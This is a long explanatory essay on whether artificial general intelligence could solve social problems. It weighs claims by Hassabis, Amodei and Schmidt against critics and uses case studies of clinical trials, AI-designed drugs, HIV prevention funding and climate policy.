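# What Would AGI Solve? Social Problems, Human Institutions and the Limits of Intelligence

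## The claim that AGI will solve social problems, and the reply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several people trying to build it say it will cure most diseases, end poverty and make climate change manageable. Their critics reply that many of these problems persist even though experts already know how to reduce them, and that governments, courts and voters would still have to make the hard choices, even with better advice.

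Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave the claim its best-known phrase when he said that AGI can solve "root-node problems". Lindsay (2025) quotes him in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical essay on AGI and national security. A root-node problem is one whose solution opens the way to solving many others, as all the branches of a tree diagram grow from its root node. Hassabis's model case is protein folding, which involves predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In a Stanford conversation introduced by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that fifty years of laboratory work had yielded about 150,000 structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted some 200 million, at a few seconds each. DeepMind made the predictions freely available, and by his count three million researchers now use them.

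Hassabis extends the pattern from biology to society. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) suggested to him that redistributing the wealth of an abundant world would take a major political revolution, and asked how that would happen. Hassabis replied that he had not spent much time on the question, and turned to energy. He argued that if AI helps to deliver fusion, better batteries or superconductors, energy will cost almost nothing, so desalination plants can run anywhere near a coast and water shortages will disappear. He did not expect collective action on climate change to come quickly enough, and saw no way out except more technology. Earlier that year, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he had cited countries' failure to cooperate on climate as a reason to doubt that they would agree on rules for AI.

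Hassabis agrees with his critics that political will is scarce, but he draws the opposite conclusion and looks for technologies that need less of it.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this reply in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in Arena Magazine in early 2025. He wrote that an AI system might have creative ideas for repairing American healthcare or defence procurement, but many people have had such ideas for decades, and the political will to carry out reform is missing. He still finds rapid progress in biology plausible and worries that bad regulation will delay it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a similar objection, using city water supply as his example.

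The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, goes further and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It objects that earlier sellers of technical fixes had to show how their product would solve the problem at hand, whereas the promise of AGI comes with no such account and is still used to justify investment and the costs that go with it. Meanwhile, the ordinary work of building political will, cooperating across borders and paying for people to rebuild their homes gets overlooked. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) advises readers to ask which social or political problems a person promoting AGI wants to paper over. The missing account of how AGI would solve such problems is a more serious objection than the profit motive, since a promise can be true even if companies profit from it.

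Even the optimists see a role for politics. Hassabis told Perrigo that people would probably still want power in a world of plenty, and that this "has to be addressed politically". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a passage that Lindsay quotes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. The critics' case is about that condition of good governance. The two sides disagree about how far a technology can reduce the agreement needed to solve a problem. A country can switch to clean energy out of self-interest if it is cheaper than dirty energy, but when somebody must still pay or give way, people have to decide who.

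Some of the criticism from 2025 rested on doubts about what AI could do, and part of it is now out of date. The AI Now Institute dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, as a test of narrow, closed questions. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The following month OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude produced over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research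 and development, under human supervision and by the company's own rating. AI is still weak at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues found in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, that AI agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. None of this proves that AGI is near, and Lindsay puts the chance of its appearing by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. But a reply that depends on AI staying weak is unlikely to hold up, whereas Ball grants the capability and asks what it would change.

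### What AGI means, and three ways to defer to it

Definitions of AGI differ, often according to the interests of the people giving them. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender cite, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit, which a system could reach by selling office software without addressing any social problem. Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and his test is whether a system could have arrived at general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. Superintelligence usually refers to a later stage, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

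The verb "defer" causes more trouble than the noun, because people use it for three different things.

Postponing means leaving a social problem alone now because one expects later AI to solve it. For example, according to the AI Now Institute, former Google head Eric Schmidt dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, arguing that humans are not set up to coordinate on climate and that AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.

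"Handing back" means that AI supplies analysis or options, but human institutions must still choose and act. For example, an AI system might draft a faster procedure for clinical trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration and Congress would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

Handing over a decision means giving an AI system the authority to make it. For example, a legislature might empower an AI system to license new drugs without any official's signature.

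Postponing affects when a problem is decided, while handing back and handing over affect who decides it, so a government can do more than one of them. If it postpones a problem for ten years and the AI arrives as promised, it must then choose between taking the AI's advice and letting the AI decide. If it only takes advice, the same ministries, courts and voters face the same disagreement with better information. People who recommend postponing seldom say which they mean. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who examine postponing for the problems that advanced AI itself creates, are more explicit.

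### Returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account by a developer of what more intelligence can and cannot speed up. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, independently carry out tasks that take days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment or people. Millions of copies run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the dangers of AI.

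Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal return from economics, where it means the gain from adding one more unit of something, such as one more pilot to an air force. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots are useless. Amodei rejects both the extreme view that such a system would transform the world within days and the opposite view that it would add very little because data and social factors limit the pace of change.

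A little arithmetic shows why the answer varies so much. Take a project that needs ten years, four of them for analysis and six for waiting on experiments. Analysis at a hundred times the speed shrinks the four years to about two weeks, and the project still takes six years. A problem that consists only of analysis would shrink a hundredfold. Everything depends on the share of the work that thinking does not speed up, and Amodei names five things that make up that share:

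- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rates, and so do conversations between people. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, each building on the last, so a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can cut.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
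- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies in orbit around one another, tiny errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and the behaviour of governments slow things down, and an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the aims its designers or users intend, would not break laws or hurt people to get past them. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, all of which work.
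- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

Amodei argues that these limits are severe over a few years, but that intelligence gradually "routes around" most of them, although they never disappear completely and the laws of physics stay fixed. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or build the accelerator that produces the missing data. He estimates that in biology this would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, but acknowledges that this is a guess. A LessWrong comment in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he is too cautious, since nobody can be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it.

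Amodei gives two kinds of examples of how AI might get around constraints from humans. It might improve the science so much that human trials become cheaper or less necessary, which would require no permission beyond what research already needs. It might also help to reform the trial system or set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, but somebody would have to consent to those changes. Ball focuses on the second kind in Arena Magazine, arguing that AI will certainly produce ideas for reform, but that whether they matter in the political process is "an entirely separate question".

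Amodei also suggests signs that a problem has high returns to intelligence, and these help in assessing social problems too. In biology, a tiny number of people make the great discoveries, often repeatedly, which points to skill over luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The obstacle was a lack of insight. A reform that every expert commission has recommended for thirty years is already well known, so something else is preventing its adoption.

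### A list of obstacles

"Some other reason" and "political will" are too vague for comparing cases. Amodei's category of human constraints is also broad, since it covers safety laws, voters' habits and corrupt ministries. The case chapters therefore use a list of seven more specific obstacles. The table applies each one to the same invented case, a town that wants a flood wall.

| Obstacle | How it could stop the flood wall |
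|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Engineers cannot tell how high the river will rise. |
| Cost | They know the height, and the town cannot afford the wall. |
| Conflicting interests | The wall protects one bank and sends the water to the other. |
| Conflicting values | Some residents put safety first and others the old riverfront that the wall would destroy; no measurement settles which matters more. |
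| Inability to commit | The council promises yearly payments to farmers whose fields will flood. The farmers refuse, because the next council could cancel them. |
| Weak implementation | The council approves the wall, but the builder skimps on concrete and nobody maintains the pumps. |
| Lack of legitimacy | An outside board orders the wall without hearing the residents, who fight a plan that is technically sound. |

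Implementation here means getting the people and bodies whose cooperation a chosen policy needs to carry it out. A decision has legitimacy when its standing gives those bound by it reason to accept it even if they disagree. In a collective action problem, all would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving the work to others. Such problems usually combine conflicting interests with an inability to commit.

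The list is only a sorting device. It isn't based on a theory or dataset, its entries overlap, and most real problems involve several of them at once. It also can't be used to predict what AI can do. More intelligence clearly helps with missing knowledge and often with cost, but it might also find a route for the wall that floods nobody, or detect the thin concrete from photographs. Judging how far such help goes requires looking at the cases.

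### Older versions of the argument

The dispute is older than AGI. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, popularised the term "technological fix" and defended the idea in a 1966 essay, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* He argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to change their behaviour. A technological fix recasts the problem so that far fewer people have to change. For example, engineers could desalinate seawater instead of persuading people to use less fresh water. Hassabis gave almost the same example nearly sixty years later. But Weinberg conceded that a fix may leave the deeper problem in place or create a new one. His main claim was that technology gives society more options and more time.

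Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the classic statement of the opposing view in their 1973 paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called the problems of chess and mathematics "tame" because a player or mathematician knows what a solution looks like and when the work is finished. They called the problems of social policy "wicked". These have no agreed formulation, and describing poverty as a lack of income rather than a lack of schooling, for example, already favours one remedy over another. Wicked problems also have no point at which the work is done, and their solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Every attempt has consequences, because a planner cannot build a motorway through a district as an experiment and then restore the district.

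DeepMind's successes have come on tame problems. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduces, Hassabis tells Jonathan Levin, the university's president, that games suited the company's early work partly because they have a clear objective function, the quantity that designers set an AI system to maximise. Protein folding has one as well, since proteins tend to fold into shapes with low free energy. Nobody has written down such a quantity for a well-run city, and people who tried would disagree about what belongs in it. Intelligence can still help with wicked problems, because many of them contain tame parts. Engineers can work out whether a flood wall will hold, for example, whatever the residents think of the riverfront. But AlphaFold is weak evidence that AI could solve the parts that are not tame.

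Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, see the old hope of escaping politics in writing about AGI. They compare the AGI in such books to the alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, because it is supposed to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Their essay also builds on work that calls it a category error to treat large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. That view is hard to reconcile with systems that now carry out long tasks alone, but the point about institutions does not depend on it.

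### How fast institutions can take AI up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the point about institutions to explain how fast AI will spread. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods and capabilities, from innovation, which turns these into products, and diffusion, the slow spread of those products through the economy and the state. Each stage has its own speed limit, and diffusion has the lowest because it depends on how fast people and organisations change. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged buildings, machines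 and work around electric power. He adds that diffusion in other fields requires changes to institutions, laws and norms.

In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, and that this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Faster laboratory research, for example, does little for a patient whose hospital has not changed. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, highlights their further argument that laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature today because legislators would aim at the wrong targets.

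*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, criticizes the theory. It accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow where safety is at stake, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate a technology that could change what it means to be human. Anthropic's figures on its own code suggest a narrower correction. A software company can adopt its own tool without anyone else's consent. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and diffusion there took little more than a year. A hospital needs the agreement of regulators, insurers, doctors and patients. How fast AI can spread seems to depend on how many parties have to agree, so an average for the whole economy is a poor guide to any one social problem.

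Amodei and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor agree more than the titles of their essays suggest, since all three expect institutions to slow AI down. Amodei treats most of this resistance as a drawback and expects intelligence to gradually overcome it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to those systems "and should be". In their view, a government that removed all these limits to get the benefits sooner would also give up its means of controlling the risks.

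## Disease: from finding a cure to ending an illness

Disease is the strongest case for AGI. Nearly everybody wants less of it, and for Alzheimer's, many cancers and many other diseases, the main obstacle is not yet knowing what would work. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He thinks this could bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he had no rigorous method for producing this list.

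The forecast depends on how often biologists make major discoveries. Amodei estimates that they make about one a year, usually a new tool or technique such as genome sequencing, CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. At that rate, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years' worth of discoveries.

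He cites the small number of discoverers and the long delay over CRISPR. He also points to successful projects that began as cheap afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. Many lines of research do not depend on one another's results, so copies of an AI could pursue hundreds of them at once. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs laboratory robots or people to run them. It could produce better data, which answers the common complaint that AI can only analyse the data it gets.

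Some of this evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets money, students and equipment that make a second more likely, so repeated success doesn't measure skill alone. Amodei notes that the scientific community often delayed promising work, such as mRNA vaccines, for years by failing to support it. An AI that spotted the vaccines' promise earlier would still have needed somebody to pay for the experiments. The independence of the lines of work is better evidence, because independent experiments can at least run side by side, even if each takes a fixed time.

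Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, since some experiments must wait for the results of others. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complains that he assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for the whole period. Amodei anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to keep improving but thinks other factors will limit what the improvement achieves. In medicine, one of the largest of those factors is the need to test drugs on people.

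### From a molecule to a patient

The table follows a new drug from the laboratory to the clinic and applies the obstacles from the flood-wall example.

| Stage | What happens | Main obstacle | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body and design a molecule that acts on it. | Missing knowledge | Companies, universities and research funders |
| Animal tests | Researchers look for harm and benefit in animals, which often respond differently from people. | Missing knowledge | The company, within rules on safety and animal research |
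| Phase 1 trial | A small group, often of healthy volunteers, takes the drug so that doctors can check its safety and dose. | Missing knowledge | An ethics board and, in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Phase 2 trial | Patients take it, and doctors look for the first signs that it works. | Missing knowledge | The same bodies, and the company, which chooses whether to go on |
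| Phase 3 trial | A larger group of patients takes the drug, a placebo or an existing treatment. | Cost, much of it due to long waits for results | Investors, and the regulator, which sets the standard of proof |
| Approval | Officials weigh the benefits against the harms. | Conflicting values, over how much risk is acceptable | The regulator |
| Payment | Buyers and the manufacturer settle a price. | Conflicting interests | The manufacturer, insurers, health ministries and donors |
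| Delivery | Clinics find patients, treat them and keep the drug in stock. | Weak implementation, and donors' inability to commit | Health ministries, donors, clinics and patients |

Suppose the earlier ten-year project is a drug programme, with four years for discovery and six for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole programme takes 6.4. Instant discovery would save only about five more months. Any further savings would have to come from trials and approval, which depend on how fast patients' bodies respond and on what regulators require.

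Companies could test hundreds of drugs at the same time, so a six-year wait does not alone rule out Amodei's forecast. The wait becomes a problem when developers need results from one drug's trials to develop the next. At 6.4 years a cycle, only one full cycle fits into a decade. If trials and approval took one year, a cycle would take 1.4 years and seven would fit. Amodei expects drug developers to need "a few tries", so his forecast depends on much shorter trials.

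### Better drugs and faster trials

Amodei thinks better drugs will shorten trials. He accepts that bureaucracy causes delay, but blames much of it on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell its benefit from chance. The statistics support him, because the number of patients needed in a simple comparison of two groups falls with the square of the effect. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. His example of a faster approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, he argues, should have approved in about two.

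Amodei later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, disputes this version of the forecast in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that share. But however confident the drug's designers are, doctors must still recruit patients at many sites, give the drug time to act and wait for side effects.

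Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Companies can predict fairly well which drugs will work, but they decline to pay for the trials needed to prove it. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company must enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and spend $500 million to $1 billion.

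Amodei's argument still partly holds for osteoporosis. A drug that stopped nearly all fractures could prove its benefit in a smaller or shorter trial, because the difference would be clear after far fewer fractures. Safety testing is harder to speed up. If 300 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people, however well the drug works, and some harms appear only after years. The COVID vaccine trials were also able to show a difference within months because the virus was infecting so many people, an advantage that few drugs share.

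Companies can also shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and reliably predicts it. Bone density, for example, can be a surrogate for fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent.

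AI could help find such markers, but regulators would still have to accept them. For bone density, that took 12 years. According to Teslo, the science was good enough, but the trial data was scattered among companies, and no company had much reason to pay for a measure that its competitors could use for free. Besides this collective action problem, the official procedure was long and opaque.

Teslo proposes that the United States adopt Australia's system for phase 1 trials, the first tests of a treatment in humans. In the United States, an ethics board and the FDA both review most of these trials. In Australia, an ethics committee with scientific expertise approves most of them, and researchers only notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told Teslo that trials start about twice as fast there, although informal interviews are weak evidence for the exact figure.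 American officials would have to accept one review instead of two, but the change requires no scientific discovery. Faster early trials would also improve the AI systems, which Teslo says have learned mostly from data on cells and animals and need data from people.

### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is the clearest test of AI in drug discovery. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and that existing drugs can slow but not reverse. Insilico used AI first to identify the protein TNIK as a target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. The paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. Insilico then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

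The phase 2a trial, which the medical news outlet AJMC describes in *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, enrolled 71 patients for 12 weeks. The trial randomly assigned patients to a placebo (17 patients) or one of three dosing schedules (18 patients each), and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. The researchers mainly tested whether the drug was safe, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml, with an interval of −116.1 to 75.6.

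The difference is about 119 ml in the drug's favour. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts it between just below zero and about 250 ml, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 patients on the 60 mg dose had serious adverse events, against three of the 17 on placebo. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, reported no serious safety issues and said that side effects went away when patients stopped taking the drug. With groups this small, the difference in serious adverse events may also be due to chance, but it appeared at the dose that the company highlights for its benefit.

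Insilico has since moved to phase 3, and the first patient received a dose in September 2026. The company planned to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks of treatment with the drug or a placebo, according to *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial covers 47 Chinese centres and that its main measure is the yearly loss of lung capacity. The molecule took 18 months to find, but the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said in the announcement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all went well, which would mean 2029 or 2030.

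Success at that point is far from certain. Two phase 3 trials of an earlier drug for the same disease ended early after enrolling 1,306 patients between them. Payment may also be a problem. The two older lung-fibrosis drugs are losing patent protection and becoming cheaper, so they will be hard for a new drug to displace, according to an expert quoted in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*.

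Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has much stronger results. The Japanese company Takeda bought it in 2022 for $4 billion and tested it in two phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients in total (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*). The table gives the results after 16 weeks, from Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Apremilast is an existing pill.

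| Share of patients at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 percent improvement, first trial | 61.3% | 16.8% | 5% |
| At least 90 percent improvement, second trial | 51.9% | 15.9% | 4% |
| Completely clear skin, first trial | 33.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Completely clear skin, second trial | 25.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

In June 2026 zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a more recent competitor, in a direct comparison. More than 35 percent of patients on Takeda's pill had completely clear skin at week 16, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI, but does not explain how much of the design AI did. The target was not new, since Sotyktu blocks the same protein. The trials are good evidence that zasocitinib works, but AI's contribution is harder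 to judge from them.

They also fit Teslo's argument about where the money goes. Psoriasis is visible on the skin, a trial can show a result in 16 weeks, and Takeda forecasts peak sales of $3 billion to $6 billion a year for psoriasis and a related arthritis. Even so, Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, more than four years after buying the drug. One successful drug cannot show that AI has raised the overall success rate. When AJMC reported on rentosertib in 2025, AI-discovered drugs had been failing in phase 2 about as often as others.

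### Lenacapavir: a drug that works and the money to deliver it

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record after approval because people generally get to use new drugs, even though developing them is cumbersome. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, is a demanding test of that claim. It shows what can happen once a solution exists, although it is not an AI success. People need it only twice a year, whereas the older preventive pills must be taken daily. The US State Department cites 99.9 percent effectiveness in large trials, according to RTTNews' *US-Led Partnership To Provide 1 Mln Lenacapavir To Help End HIV Transmission* (2026).

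Lenacapavir reached sub-Saharan Africa in late 2025, the same year the United States approved it for HIV prevention. In *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026), the Global Fund, an international partnership that pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, called the speed of this early rollout unprecedented. The price depended on agreements under which Gilead, the manufacturer, supplies the drug at no profit to the Global Fund and to PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, and has licensed six companies to make generic versions. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia in November 2026, with Uganda next and Zimbabwe due in early 2027, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

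Over the same period, funding decisions damaged the services that would have to deliver it. In January 2025 President Trump paused US foreign aid for 90 days, and the State Department ordered PEPFAR projects to stop work. Officials later exempted some life-saving services, but cancellations and restrictions continued. *HIV science races ahead as funding crisis threatens to widen access gap* (Akankwatsa, 2026) reports on a survey of 166 organisations that deliver PEPFAR services in 46 countries. More than half had lost at least one funding award. Partly as a result, 1,714 places that offered HIV services closed, and 1,010 of these were public clinics or other public health facilities. Some organisations ran short of condoms, laboratory supplies and preventive drugs. A separate analysis found that PEPFAR treated 77,163 (14.2 percent) fewer children in the 2025 financial year than the year before.

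The US government was also paying for lenacapavir. In April 2026, it and the Global Fund raised their joint target from two million people to three million by 2028. The first deliveries had already reached nine African countries. Tom Ellman of Doctors Without Borders called the extra million "a tiny fraction" of what was needed (Reuters, *Global Fund expands commitment to improve access to HIV drug*, 2026).

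A generous calculation supports Ellman. About 1.3 million people catch HIV each year, by Gilead's figure. If three million people with a 2 percent yearly risk of infection took lenacapavir for a full year, and it protected them all, it would prevent 60,000 infections, less than 5 percent of the yearly total. Careful targeting would prevent more, and AI could help with that, but reaching most people at risk would take far more doses and staff.

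The State Department gives priority to countries with many HIV cases and enough infrastructure to distribute lenacapavir. The infrastructure criterion makes it more likely that patients will receive the doses, but a country whose clinics close may find it harder to meet. In an opinion piece, *Generic Lenacapavir Could Transform HIV Prevention* (2026), Global Fund head Peter Sands presented delivery as the remaining task. Delivery also depends on donors keeping their promises beyond the next budget or election, and a better forecast of infections does not oblige them to do so.

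So Amodei's claim about medicine's good record holds for how quickly lenacapavir arrived, but much less for how many people the drug has reached. He allows for part of this gap in his forecast. He guesses that about half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says this would take a huge effort in philanthropy and political advocacy as well as in global health.

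### Inventions that are easier to deliver

Amodei also replies that some inventions make delivery easier. Lenacapavir does this to a degree, since two injections a year leave fewer chances to forget a dose. He gives the stronger example of malaria, which health workers must treat each time someone catches it, whereas a single-dose vaccine would need only one visit. He would also use AI to improve logistics and the mathematical models behind eradication campaigns, and notes that such campaigns ended smallpox in the 1970s.

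A single-dose vaccine still needs approval, a buyer and somebody to give the injection, but a health ministry can introduce it through existing procedures, and each person or parent can accept or refuse it. Amodei worries that people who refuse AI-enabled benefits could fall further and further behind, but he does not think it ethical to force them. He hopes that better public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, will persuade most of them. He also observes that people usually adopt new technology when they can choose it individually, and that the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

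That observation counts against Amodei's most ambitious proposals for malaria. One is to release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from transmitting disease and spreads to other mosquitoes. Another is to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria with a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so spreads through a wild population. Either method could replace the treatment of millions of people with one or a few releases.

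Each needs its own collective decision, because nobody living in the area can opt out. Somebody must have the authority to approve the release, hear objections and answer for any damage. This is harder with a gene drive, because mosquitoes cross borders and a change that spreads by itself may be impossible to reverse. AI could help predict the ecological effects and design safeguards. But if one country wanted to eliminate the species and its neighbour refused, the two governments would still have to decide whether the release could go ahead.

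## Climate change: waiting for better technology

Limiting climate change requires agreement between governments on a far larger scale than releasing mosquitoes does. A tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so a country that pays to cut its emissions shares the benefit with every other country. Governments have negotiated over emissions since the early 1990s, but fossil fuel emissions are higher now than they were then. Some technologists therefore put more hope in inventions than in more talks.

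### Schmidt's bet

The best-known version comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. On 1 October 2024 he spoke at an energy summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he funds, according to the technology newsletter Disconnect. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* quotes his remarks. Schmidt listed some ways to limit data centres' power consumption, such as better battery materials, but said that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp them all. Asked whether the industry could meet those needs and still keep pace with climate goals, he replied that the world would miss the goals in any case, because "we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy demand would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

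Hanna and Bender report this as advice not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Schmidt's answer was narrower. He spoke of AI in general, and he rejected the idea of constraining AI, not climate policy as a whole. He also did not explain how AI would solve the problem. The following July, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying "we certainly don't know what superintelligence will bring".

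Schmidt defended only the bet on letting data centres grow despite their emissions. But his premise that the world is too disorganised to reach its goals also makes a broader bet attractive, which is to postpone climate policy in general.

The two bets put very different amounts of emissions at stake. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, according to its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1 percent of what the world now emits from fossil fuels. A government that eases off on climate policy risks slower cuts to the other 99 percent.

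Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects even to the cheaper bet. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, he points to Schmidt's large financial stake in AI and says that Schmidt assumes AI will justify almost any environmental damage. He also argues that the language models using most of the power are the wrong kind of AI for climate work, since they could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles. The remark about puzzles is out of date, now that such models write research mathematics. Marcus also demands that independent scientists estimate the odds, and that society rather than a few billionaires place the bet. Those demands do not depend on how capable the models are.

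### Friedman's superintelligence

Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, argues against waiting in his Project Syndicate essay *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026). He imagines that by 2035 humanity has spent $15 trillion building a superintelligence and asks it how people can live longer, more prosperous lives. It replies that they must first decarbonise the world economy, which takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and that they have had the plan since the early 2020s. It says it is only "reading your own research back to you". By then the work is also harder, because people have burned more fossil fuel to power data centres, borrowed heavily to build them and lost a decade.

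Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem" that the technology industry mistakes for a lack of information. He wants the United States to tax carbon, as Singapore does, and to modernise its electricity grid, though he admits that American politics will make both difficult. China has built long-distance lines that carry clean power from its western provinces to its coastal cities, and Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewables.

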